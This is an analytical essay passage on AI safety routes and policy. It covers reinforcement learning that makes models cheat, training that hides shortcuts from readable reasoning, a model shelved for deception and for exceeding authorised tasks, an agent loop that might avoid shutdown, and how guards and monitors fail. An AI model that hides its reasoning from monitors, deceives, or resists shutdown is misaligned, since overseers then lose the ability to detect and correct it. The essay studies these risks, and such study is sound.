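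Byrnes's evidence in 2025 was partly theoretical and partly reports from heavy users that the new reasoning models lied and cheated more than older ones. Later tests of models from several companies also found more cheating after this kind of training. Some of it comes from badly designed tasks that reward cheating, and companies can fix those. Byrnes compares the remaining problem to an exchange rate, with developers giving up some trustworthiness for more competence. He doesn't know whether they could avoid giving up any.

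One reason for optimism is that reinforcement learning supplies very little information. An automatic pass-or-fail check on a 10,000-token attempt supplies at most one bit, while 10,000 tokens of human text supply 10,000 bits if each token contains one bit that the model could not predict. This may explain why a model still sounds human after a lot of reinforcement learning.

But changing a model's goals might not take much information. A person who decides to get promoted by any means keeps nearly all his knowledge and manners, and his colleagues may not notice the change for months. The share of a model's training that comes from imitation is therefore better evidence of how it will sound than of how it will act when it could gain by cheating.

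### Reasoning that people can no longer read

In October 2026, Google gave an unusually clear example of how training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. During a small training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to shortcuts became 61 percent less common in the reasoning, but solutions with the features of a shortcut became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent during the run.

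If those features are a fair measure of shortcuts, 100 shortcuts at the start would have become 126 by the end, and the number the model did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was nearly solved. In a similar run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so penalising the reasoning probably caused the drop. Google did not use this run for any product, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives it as an example of why the company does not penalise a model's reasoning. Other developers can follow the same rule if they notice when their training penalises reasoning.

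Other causes of unreadable reasoning are harder to avoid. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies two abilities that could make reasoning less informative. One is solving problems without writing any reasoning down. The other is controlling what the reasoning contains, for instance by leaving something out on request. The first improves as a model's perplexity falls. Perplexity is a measure of how well a model predicts text:

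$$\text{perplexity} = e^{\text{average loss}}$$

A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence for the same connection and argues that every leading company should publish its figures.

Pretraining works by lowering perplexity, so this problem comes from the central process in scaled learning. Even if a company avoided penalising its model's reasoning, each new model might still need to write less of it down. OpenAI cautions that the two abilities are imperfect proxies for how easily people can monitor a model, but concludes that monitoring models through their written reasoning will get harder as they become more intelligent.

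Changes in a network's design can have the same effect. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, a network that passes its calculations through the same layers several times before it writes each token, so it can think more between words. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers say Astra reasons less in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote both the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes and OpenAI's November study. In December, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that people are finding frontier models harder to oversee.

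The evidence on whether models can control what they write is more mixed. In March 2026, OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at this and got worse with more training after pretraining. By November, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can improve this control. Cheng points out that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for it did not exist yet.

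Some research suggests that training can also make reasoning more informative. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) presents this as something that reinforcement learning with automatic checks can produce without anybody aiming for it. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning, $R$, is informative about its output, $Y$. They measure this by the mutual information between the two:

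$$I(R;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid R)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is a reader's uncertainty about the output before seeing the reasoning, and $H(Y \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If four outputs were equally likely and the reasoning showed for certain which one would follow, it would provide two bits of information. The researchers tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less informative because of other training, and monitoring improved in all three.

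A practical advantage of the method is that it does not train the model against a monitor, so it does not directly teach the model to fool one. But a monitor could predict what a model will do from its written reasoning without learning why. A model could write that it was about to recommend a certain supplier, and then do so, without mentioning that it chose the supplier because its computers would be easy to break into. Bakker and Anwar's result is a good reason to think developers could slow the decline of readable reasoning, but it is less convincing evidence that they could get a more capable model to write out reasoning it can do silently.

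### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. According to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards for alignment. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

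Testing worked in this case, because OpenAI found a problem and acted on it before customers had the model, though a model that was better at deception might have passed the same tests. The decision is also evidence against the idea that language models become better behaved as they improve. A company with years of experience on this route trained a new version of a leading model, and it behaved too badly for the company to sell. This does not prove that reinforcement learning caused the bad behaviour, and OpenAI released another version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

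### How far today's models are a guide

*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023) argues that researchers cannot learn much about a general intelligence from the good behaviour of language models. The essay compares this to studying gorillas' brains to learn how to win arguments about ethics with people. It argues that language models were safe because they could not make long, hidden plans, and that for the same reason they would never make great scientific discoveries. A change that removed this limit would also remove what kept them safe. The change in design might be small, and the developers might still think of the system as just another language model.

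The essay's prediction about discoveries has held up poorly, but its warning about small changes in design now looks better. Adding loops to a network, for example, weakens one of the main reasons for trusting what the model writes. In 2023, one participant in the essay's discussion gave about a 15 percent chance that AI would be able to automate research while still needing to write down any serious plan, and another thought the chance was much higher. The connection between perplexity and silent reasoning is a reason to lower both estimates.

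The same participant objected that "nearly no data" was an exaggeration, because researchers can deliberately give a model a fault and study how to detect or remove it. Bakker and Anwar did this in their experiments. Greenblatt likewise expects human feedback, methods for examining a network's inner workings, and precautions against untrustworthy AI to carry over to very different systems. They might, but correcting a model that already has mostly human habits is easier than creating concern for people in a system that has none.

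Readable reasoning is the advantage that depends most on how current models are built and trained. It exists because the networks do little thinking per token and developers leave the written reasoning alone, and scaled learning could continue without either condition. Scaled learning seems more likely to keep needing enormous computation, at least for the first company to reach each new level of ability. Byrnes's claims about training with little computation and a sudden takeoff concern a method that nobody has found, so no test of a language model can confirm or refute them.

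His argument about aims applies to any system that gets its aims mainly from reward, including a language model if its developers rely heavily enough on reinforcement learning. It might not apply to a brain-like system with a well-designed reward function. Language models seem easier to align as long as they get most of their aims from imitation, but companies are adding reinforcement learning to make them more capable, and nobody knows how much they can add before the models are no longer easier to align.

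## AI systems designed from the start to be safer

Some researchers want to build AI whose design makes it safe, so that less depends on correcting its behaviour after training. Two of the most developed proposals are Scientist AI, which would answer questions without having goals of its own, and guaranteed safe AI, which would come with a mathematical proof of a limit on the harm it could do. Both would probably rely on large neural networks, so they are closer to scaled learning than to brain-like AI or emulation.

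### How Scientist AI would learn

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and twelve colleagues proposed Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). In June 2025, Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, to build it.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account so far in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They trace unwanted goals in language models to two sources. A model that learns to imitate people may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and a model that learns from human approval may say whatever wins approval. Byrnes, by contrast, thinks imitation is the main thing keeping language models fairly safe. Both views could be partly right, since people write plenty that is kind and plenty that is manipulative.

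Scientist AI would learn from human writing without imitating it. A program first sorts the training data, entering measurements, the results of running code and proved theorems as facts, and almost everything else as a record that somebody said something. If a newspaper reports that a new drug cures migraine, the dataset records only that the newspaper said so on a certain date, and the system has to estimate whether the drug works.

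A part called the Explainer then suggests statements that might account for the records. The drug might work, or the company that makes it might have paid for the article. The Explainer must always include the possibility that the claim is simply true. A second part, the Predictor, gives each statement a probability and uses these to answer questions. Suppose somebody asks whether the drug will beat a placebo in its next trial, $y$, and the Explainer suggests that it matters whether the first trial was properly run, $z$. The Predictor could then calculate

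$$P(y) = P(z)\,P(y\mid z) + P(\text{not } z)\,P(y\mid \text{not } z)$$

If the system assigns a 60 percent probability to the first trial being sound, and gives the drug an 80 percent chance of success if it was and 20 percent if it was not, the drug's overall chance of success is 56 percent. The full system would average over several such explanations and could show them to the user. Its answers are meant to be calibrated, so that about 56 percent of the statements it rates at 56 percent turn out to be true.

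### Keeping goals out of the Predictor

Accurate prediction can become a dangerous goal if the predictions affect the world. Suppose people ask a widely trusted system how likely a bank is to fail this month. If it answers 5 percent, customers stay calm and the chance really is 5 percent. If it answers 90 percent, they withdraw their money and the chance really is 90 percent. Either answer would be accurate. If developers reward the system for the accuracy of its published forecasts, it might learn to give whichever answer makes the world easier to predict.

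Bengio and colleagues therefore propose a rule called consequence-invariance, which forbids developers from training or selecting a Predictor based on what happens after it answers. Each training run uses a fixed set of past data. Later events can go into the dataset for a future version, but only as ordinary records. When several answers would each make themselves true, as with the bank, separate code chooses between them using rules people can read and audit.

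The paper illustrates the effect with a number that moves up or down by one at each step, where the prediction influences which way it moves. If the Predictor has to treat up and down alike, it cannot steer the number to +5 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally hard towards −5. But it could hold the number at zero, because zero stays the same when up and down are swapped. The rule therefore blocks only some kinds of steering, and the paper does not work out how much protection it would give in the real world.

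The rule would also be hard to follow over many years. A company that keeps only the designs its customers like is selecting Predictors by their consequences, even if no single training run does so. This pressure is much weaker than reinforcement learning, but it would push Predictors toward pleasing people.

### The guardrail and the safety theorem

Before the system releases an answer, the code around the Predictor uses it to estimate how likely certain harms are if the answer is released and if it is withheld. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 percent chance that the steps would work, but also a 30 percent chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system withholds the answer.

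The system makes the comparison in log-odds. If $p_1$ is the risk with the answer and $p_0$ the risk without it, the increase is

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

and the system withholds the answer when $\Delta$ reaches a chosen threshold. This scale gives a lot of weight to rare harms. Raising a risk from 0.1 to 0.2 percent gives a $\Delta$ of about 0.69, while raising one from 10 to 11 percent gives only 0.11, although the second change adds ten times as much risk. A threshold that suits unlikely disasters could therefore be too lax for harms that are already fairly common.

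The guardrail is only as honest as the Predictor behind it. Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that training produces a Predictor that would be dangerous even with the guardrail in place:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

If we sorted a huge number of untrained Predictors with randomly set parameters into groups with similar training loss, $R$ would be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. $C$ is the largest factor by which training could multiply a group's dangerous share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

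The proof is short, and its result depends on those two numbers. The paper argues that $R$ is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In its example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot has to misjudge 100 messages for each of 100 users before serious harm occurs. If 1 percent of Predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is $0.01^{10{,}000}$, or $10^{-20{,}000}$.

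The paper offers this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But mistakes often have a common cause. If 1 percent of Predictors wrongly believed that flattery is harmless, and that belief produced all 10,000 mistakes, the share would be 1 percent. Nobody can calculate $C$ or $R$ directly. Testers could show that $R$ is too large by finding many dangerous Predictors, but failing to find any would not prove that it is small. The theorem shows what researchers would need to find out, but it is not yet much reason to trust a particular system.

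### What LawZero has built

By late 2026, LawZero had published a design and a mathematical argument for Scientist AI, but no test results from a working version. The 2026 paper sets out requirements for the program that sorts facts from claims, but it does not provide a finished algorithm and leaves most of the testing to future work. The experiments on LawZero's research page show that existing open models with 8 to 32 billion weights can detect when somebody has disturbed their internal activity, often with perfect accuracy. This matters for safety because such a model might be able to tell when it is being trained, but it does not show whether Scientist AI works.

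LawZero now has the money to test its approach. It began with $40 million from philanthropists, and in July 2026 it announced that NVIDIA would donate computing resources for training and evaluating the main components. In September, LawZero (2026) announced a commitment of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026) reports that the money will pay for an office in Berlin and a Canadian computing partnership.

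LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. They would first monitor other companies' models, such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and block actions that seem too likely to cause harm. Bengio and his co-authors also hoped in 2025 that Scientist AI could help researchers build superintelligence more safely. Like developing emulation first, that plan would still leave a second transition to a more powerful AI.

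### Guaranteed safe AI

Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm, whereas guaranteed safe AI would prove a limit on it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a family of approaches with three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier guarantees that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be absolute, or it can be an upper limit on the probability of failure.

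Suppose an AI controls the pumps of a water tank that must not overflow. The world model describes how rainfall and demand change the water level. One way to prove a limit is to find a function $V$ that gives every possible state of the tank a danger score and meets three conditions:

- The score is never negative.
- The score is at least 1 whenever the tank overflows.
- Whatever the current state, the average score one step later is no higher than the score now.

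A theorem of probability then guarantees that

$$P(\text{the tank ever overflows}) \le V(x_0)$$

where $x_0$ is the state at the start. If the starting score is 0.001, the chance of an overflow is at most 0.1 percent, however long the system runs. Finding a suitable $V$ may be very hard, and a neural network could do the searching. Checking the three conditions is much easier, so nobody has to trust the network that found the function.

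The world model has to cover everything that could affect safety, but it can leave out the rest. Where its makers are unsure, they can exaggerate the dangers, for instance by assuming heavier rain than anyone has recorded. If they exaggerate too much, the proof becomes impossible, since no controller can protect a tank from unlimited rain.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas has been Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research. Dalrymple led it at first. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work, such as running power grids, under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade people to deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers", systems that let an AI act only when its actions meet a verified safety standard.

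The programme has since given up much of that plan. Dalrymple writes in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he cancelled a competition to fund a specialised machine-learning team because he expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the same abilities soon. He also thought it more likely than not that he would have chosen no winner. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million moved from that work to tools for writing and checking proofs. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

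Safeguarded AI now concentrates on those tools and on cybersecurity. The programme is spending £22 million on eight projects, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. It dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, though the first round will run to its scheduled end. The whole programme finishes at the end of 2027.

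The programme has moved from what Sandberg calls safety technology towards defensive technology. This seems a sensible use of the remaining time and money. Verified software has resisted skilled attackers in an American military project that included a piloted helicopter. But secure software would not give a general AI good aims, and the programme is no longer mainly an attempt to make a different kind of AI the norm.

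### What cheaper proofs change

In 2026, AI systems produced computer-checked proofs of several famous conjectures in mathematics and computer science. That is good news for guaranteed safe AI, because proofs about software used to take so much expert work that engineers could verify only small programs. A proof checker also gives an AI better feedback than tests, because a proof has to cover every case and a program can pass tests by handling only the cases tested.

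However, a mathematical conjecture usually has a short, precise statement that experts already agree on, whereas somebody has to write a safety specification that says what people want from a system in the world. Suppose a hospital asks for proof that a robot never gives more than the permitted dose of a drug. The proof could be correct even if the robot gave the right dose to the wrong patient. Ammann expects that as proofs become larger and easier to produce, trust will increasingly depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people will need to examine those most carefully.

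A simple limit shows why better proofs may add little. Let $b$ be the proved limit on harm within the world model, and let $m$ be the chance that reality departs from the model in a way that matters. Then

$$P(\text{harm}) \le b + m$$

If $b$ is 0.1 percent and $m$ is 5 percent, the total is at most 5.1 percent. A proof that made $b$ a thousand times smaller would lower that limit only to 5.0001 percent.

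The value of $m$ varies widely between tasks. It can be small for software, because computers nearly always follow their instructions exactly, which is one reason to start with cybersecurity. It would be much larger for an AI that advised a government, because the world model would have to include how voters, officials and foreign rivals might react. AI can help by searching for cases that a specification fails to cover, and Ammann's programme is developing tools for this. People would still have to decide whether the resulting specification matched what they intended.

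### Putting a system without goals in a loop

A common objection to Scientist AI is that anybody could turn it into an agent. A short program could query the Predictor to find which of several actions is most likely to earn a million pounds, take that action, record the result and repeat. The Predictor would still have no goals, but the program as a whole would pursue money. It might also acquire computers or avoid being shut down, because doing so would help it earn more.

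Bengio and colleagues accept that their guarantees do not prevent this. They expect useful systems to need some agency and want to put it in separate, human-readable code, with the guardrail checking each action. This is an advantage over a language model whose goals are hidden among billions of weights. An inspector could read the line that tells the program to earn a million pounds, and an operator could delete it. The Predictor would not have learned to resist the change.

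But the code around the Predictor could also find weaknesses in the guardrail without anyone intending it. Suppose it considers 10,000 plans for each task, 10 of them dangerous, and the guardrail misses 1 percent of dangerous plans. In roughly one task out of ten, at least one dangerous plan will get past it. If dangerous plans also tend to earn the most, the program will usually choose the one that got through. The safety theorem does not cover this case, because it concerns coordinated errors that arise within the Predictor, and here the coordination comes from the search through plans.

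Someone who wanted a more effective agent could also remove the guardrail altogether. Controlling who may run the Predictor, and with what code, would therefore matter about as much as how developers trained it. The objection does not show that Scientist AI would be unsafe if the people running it were careful.

### The cost of safety in competition

Developers who build Scientist AI would give up capability or time in several ways to make it safer. Averaging over 20 explanations takes at least 20 times as much computation as giving one direct answer, and the guardrail requires answering two more questions. Developers would also have to relabel an enormous amount of text and give up reinforcement learning that rewards a system for results in the world, which companies rely on to train agents.

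Bengio and colleagues argue that safety and accuracy support each other in their design, because the training that makes the Predictor accurate also penalizes coordinated deception. If they are right, the design might perform only slightly worse than less safe ones on forecasting and scientific questions. Confirming this would require LawZero or another group to compare a working Predictor with a language model that used the same amount of computation.

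If the safer design is one year behind, the gap in capability depends on the speed of progress. If the length of task that the leading AI can complete doubles every six months, the safer system can do 10-hour tasks when the leader can do 40-hour ones. If AI speeds up its own development and the length doubles every three months, the same delay leaves the safer system able to do only two-and-a-half-hour tasks. A fixed delay therefore becomes a larger disadvantage as the leading systems become more dangerous.

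A hospital might choose a system a year behind the most capable ones if it gave honest probabilities and they didn't. Ammann thinks a lack of trust is already keeping people from adopting useful AI. But a company choosing an agent to write its software would probably take the more capable system.

The world might gain a lot from waiting for a safer design, even if the leading company would not. Suppose the leading design carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe and the safer one 5 percent, and that waiting a year adds 1 percentage point of risk from other disasters. With these invented numbers, waiting reduces the total risk from 20 percent to about 6 percent. But if only the leading company waits, a rival may launch the riskier design six months later. The world would then still face a risk of about 20 percent, and the company that waited would have lost its lead.

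### Winning, guarding and legal requirements

A safer design can win by reaching general intelligence first. A design that is a year behind would have to improve faster than the leader or benefit from the leader's problems. If it made 25 percent more progress each year, it would catch up in four years, which is too late if general AI arrives in three. The leader's problems may not last long. OpenAI, for example, released another version within about two months of the news that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

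Guarding the leading system is a more realistic aim, and LawZero has chosen it for its first products. A guard doesn't have to do everything the leading system can do, and it may be especially useful if its design makes it fail in different ways. Suppose a company's own monitor and an outside guard each miss 10 percent of dangerous actions. Together they would miss only 1 percent if their mistakes are independent, but could still miss 10 percent if they have the same blind spots. A guard built from another language model, trained on much the same text, would probably share more of the monitor's blind spots than a working Scientist AI would.

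A safer AI system used to guard a more capable model will stop understanding that model if it falls too far behind. Judging a plan is often easier than making one, but a guard that can manage ten hours of work may not notice the flaw in a plan that took the equivalent of a year. The leading company would also have to let the guard see its model's actions and block some of them, and every false alarm would give the company a reason to turn the guard off.

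A legal requirement could lead companies to use a slower design that they would never choose otherwise. Regulators might demand a proved limit on harm before any kind of AI could control a power grid. A safer design that met this standard could then win that market over more capable rivals that did not. This was close to the original hope for gatekeepers, and it may be easier to achieve for a few critical uses in one country than for all powerful AI everywhere. But regulators can hardly require a safeguard that nobody has shown to work, so the demonstrations LawZero plans for 2027 could be important even if the first products are slow and expensive.

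## Slowing one route while others continue

Slowing scaled learning would give safer designs time to catch up, but it would do the same for brain-like AI. If a law or agreement restricts only the leading route, general intelligence will probably arrive later, and it will be more likely to come from an unrestricted route. Whether the slowdown is worthwhile depends on how people use the extra years and how much money and talent moves to the other routes.

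### Halving the pace of scaled learning

The invented arrival rates from the earlier comparison of routes give a rough idea of the size of the tradeoff. The rates were 0.10 a year for scaled learning, 0.02 for brain-like AI and 0.002 for emulation, and the total risks if that route came first were 20, 40 and 11.8 percent respectively.

| Policy | Average wait | Chance that brain-like AI comes first | Overall risk |
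|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 8.2 years | 16.4% | 23.1% |
| Scaled learning at half pace | 13.9 years | 27.8% | 25.3% |
| Scaled learning halted | 45.5 years | 90.9% | 37.4% |
| Scaled learning and brain-like AI both at half pace | 16.1 years | 16.1% | 23.0% |

Halving the pace of scaled learning adds 5.7 years to the average wait but raises the risk by about two percentage points, because brain-like AI becomes more likely to arrive first. Slowing both AI routes adds nearly eight years and leaves the risk about the same.

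These figures assume that nobody uses the extra time to make anything safer. Suppose the 5.7 years cut the risks of scaled learning and brain-like AI by a fraction $x$. Halving the pace of scaled learning then breaks even when

$$\frac{(1-x)(0.05\times 0.20+0.02\times 0.40)+0.002\times 0.118}{0.072}=0.231$$

which gives an $x$ of about 9 percent. Safety research would have to remove only about 1.6 percent of the remaining risk each year. That seems a fairly low bar, but there are two reasons why it could be higher.

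Other disasters can happen during the wait. If their risk is 0.1 percent a year, $x$ has to be between 10 and 11 percent, and if it is 1 percent a year, $x$ has to be about 25 percent. Also, most safety research today concerns language models, so the extra years might make only scaled learning safer. In that case, they would have to cut its risk by about 16 percent.

### Where the money and people would go

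Restricting one route could speed up the others, an effect usually called displacement. Investors already fund startups that hope to build AI with less data and computation. Stanciuc describes a growing group of "neolabs", which do research before they build products. Besides Flapping Airplanes and its $1 billion, the group includes Yann LeCun's AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026, and Mirendil, which raised $200 million in June. Asher Spector of Flapping Airplanes says its basic thesis is that demand for AI will outpace the supply of chips and data. A legal limit on chips would widen that gap, and investors would presumably pay more for any method that got around the shortage.

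If scaled learning ran at half pace and displacement raised brain-like AI's rate from 0.02 to 0.03, the overall risk would be 27.1 percent. To compensate, the extra years would have to cut the risks by about 15 percent.

Slowing scaled learning could also slow brain-like AI, because language models may soon do much of the research on how the brain learns. If brain-like AI's rate fell to 0.015, the overall risk would be 24.2 percent. It is hard to say whether this effect would be larger than displacement, the movement of people and money into brain-like AI. Language-model engineers can't easily become neuroscientists, but money can move to brain research within weeks. Displacement is probably the larger effect if the slowdown starts now, and lost research help if it starts after AI can do most of the research itself.

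### Limits on computation

Limiting computation is a natural way to slow scaled learning, since the largest training runs need thousands of chips, which regulators can count. A typical rule applies to any model trained with more than a set number of operations. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. GPT-4 exceeds that threshold, at about $2\times 10^{25}$.

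Byrnes's guess for training a brain-like mind is $2\times 10^{22}$ operations, a five-hundredth of the European threshold. A regulator could lower the threshold to $10^{22}$, but ten H100 chips can perform that many operations in about 12 days. The rule would then cover many university departments and small companies, and inspectors would have to find the one dangerous project among them. If Greenblatt is right that the first versions will be a thousand times less efficient, they would need $2\times 10^{25}$ operations and would exceed the existing threshold. But their developers would only have to double the method's efficiency to get under it.

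Limits on computation are becoming a less reliable way to slow even scaled learning. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. A rule based on the outsiders' estimates would have missed some of the world's most capable models.

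The effect on emulation depends on what the rule limits. Developers wouldn't train an emulation the way they train a language model, so a limit on training runs would barely affect it. A limit on owning chips would hinder it, because an early emulation might need 20,000 of them. Someone who wants emulation to advance relative to other routes should therefore prefer limits on training.

### How a slowdown can make a late breakthrough sharper

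Chip production would continue under limits on training because companies would still want chips to run their existing models. The hardware overhang could therefore grow throughout the slowdown. If the world's stock of chips doubled every two years, a 5.7-year delay would mean about seven times as many chips when the first general intelligence arrived. If that system were brain-like and ran on a single chip, there could be seven times as many copies of it in its first week.

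*Superintelligence 27* reports that Bostrom expected more hardware to let developers get by with less understanding of what they were building, make takeoff faster, and make it harder to limit how much hardware an AI could reach. He also expected it to give small projects a better chance of winning, and he thought they were less likely to care about safety. The one possible advantage he saw was that a faster takeoff is more likely to leave a single power in charge, with no rivals to race against.

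These effects are worst when a slowdown stops the expensive route and leaves a cheap one open. They would be milder if governments limited chip production, or if slower progress in language models led companies to buy fewer chips. But limiting production is harder to reverse, and it would take chips away from hospitals and weather forecasters as well as AI companies.

Unused research can accumulate like unused chips. Suppose a cap holds AI at one level for three years while researchers keep finding better methods at half the old pace. When the cap ends, developers can apply a year and a half of progress almost at once. People have had three extra years to prepare, but they get very little time with the intermediate systems, where they might have noticed problems while the stakes were lower.

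### Anthropic's six-week delay

In late 2026, two leading AI companies proposed ways to slow scaled learning. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks very substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the announcement as the sequel to a September essay that called for a slowdown, and *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the main passage.

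*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a much smaller effect, estimated by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is far below six weeks because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. If its engineers find better training methods in December, the run that starts in January will produce a better model than the November run would have.

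Amodei also wants a law that would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland's group estimates that a 14-day wait throughout takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. These estimates are very uncertain, but it makes sense that a short wait applied to every model would do more than a longer wait applied to one training run.

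A waiting period could also change the order in which the routes arrive, since researchers might use new AI models to work out how the cortex learns. The effect would depend largely on how the restriction was worded. A company that used its newest model to search the neuroscience literature for a learning rule could describe the work as biology, and a restriction on "frontier AI models" might not cover a small experimental system.

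Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland disagrees. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so it will probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate that agreement. If the negotiations failed, he would resume research as slowly as competition allowed.

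### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

On the day of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) summarises their two principles: the limits can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer should have to show it has enough safeguards before passing each one. The proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

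Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the measure. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for it eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from training a network to predict a very large body of text, so a measure of prediction should track progress better than a list of separate skills. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's forecast that further transformative capabilities will appear when log-perplexity (the average loss) reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. Pachocki wants developers to stop at an agreed limit until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading its chain of thought.

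A clear advantage of limiting perplexity rather than computation is that the limit would still apply to a company that found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who calls perplexity much better than computation alone, because a large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computation more efficiently.

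Comparing companies is difficult, however. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their average losses are 0.90 and 0.69. Only the second would fall within Pachocki's window, though neither model is more capable. An auditor could correct for this by dividing the total loss by the length of the text rather than by the number of tokens.

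Deliberate cheating is a more serious problem. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026) give the extreme example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text that contains a Z, so its perplexity is infinite. They think auditors would notice this but might struggle with subtler tricks, or with a company that had honest reasons for training its model to predict something other than the next token.

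### Pushing developers towards reinforcement learning

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. His main objection is that limiting pretraining would give companies a reason to do more reinforcement learning. He compares OpenAI's own models on Anthropic's capability index. Faisal reports these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
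| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A cap at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. O3's gains over GPT-4o came largely from reinforcement learning.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress would continue under such a cap. He used a linear fit to predict the capability scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from their perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 percent (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75 percent) of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models overall. If the result carries over to the leading companies, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a cap could at most roughly halve the pace of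 progress. The effect could easily be smaller, because companies unable to improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

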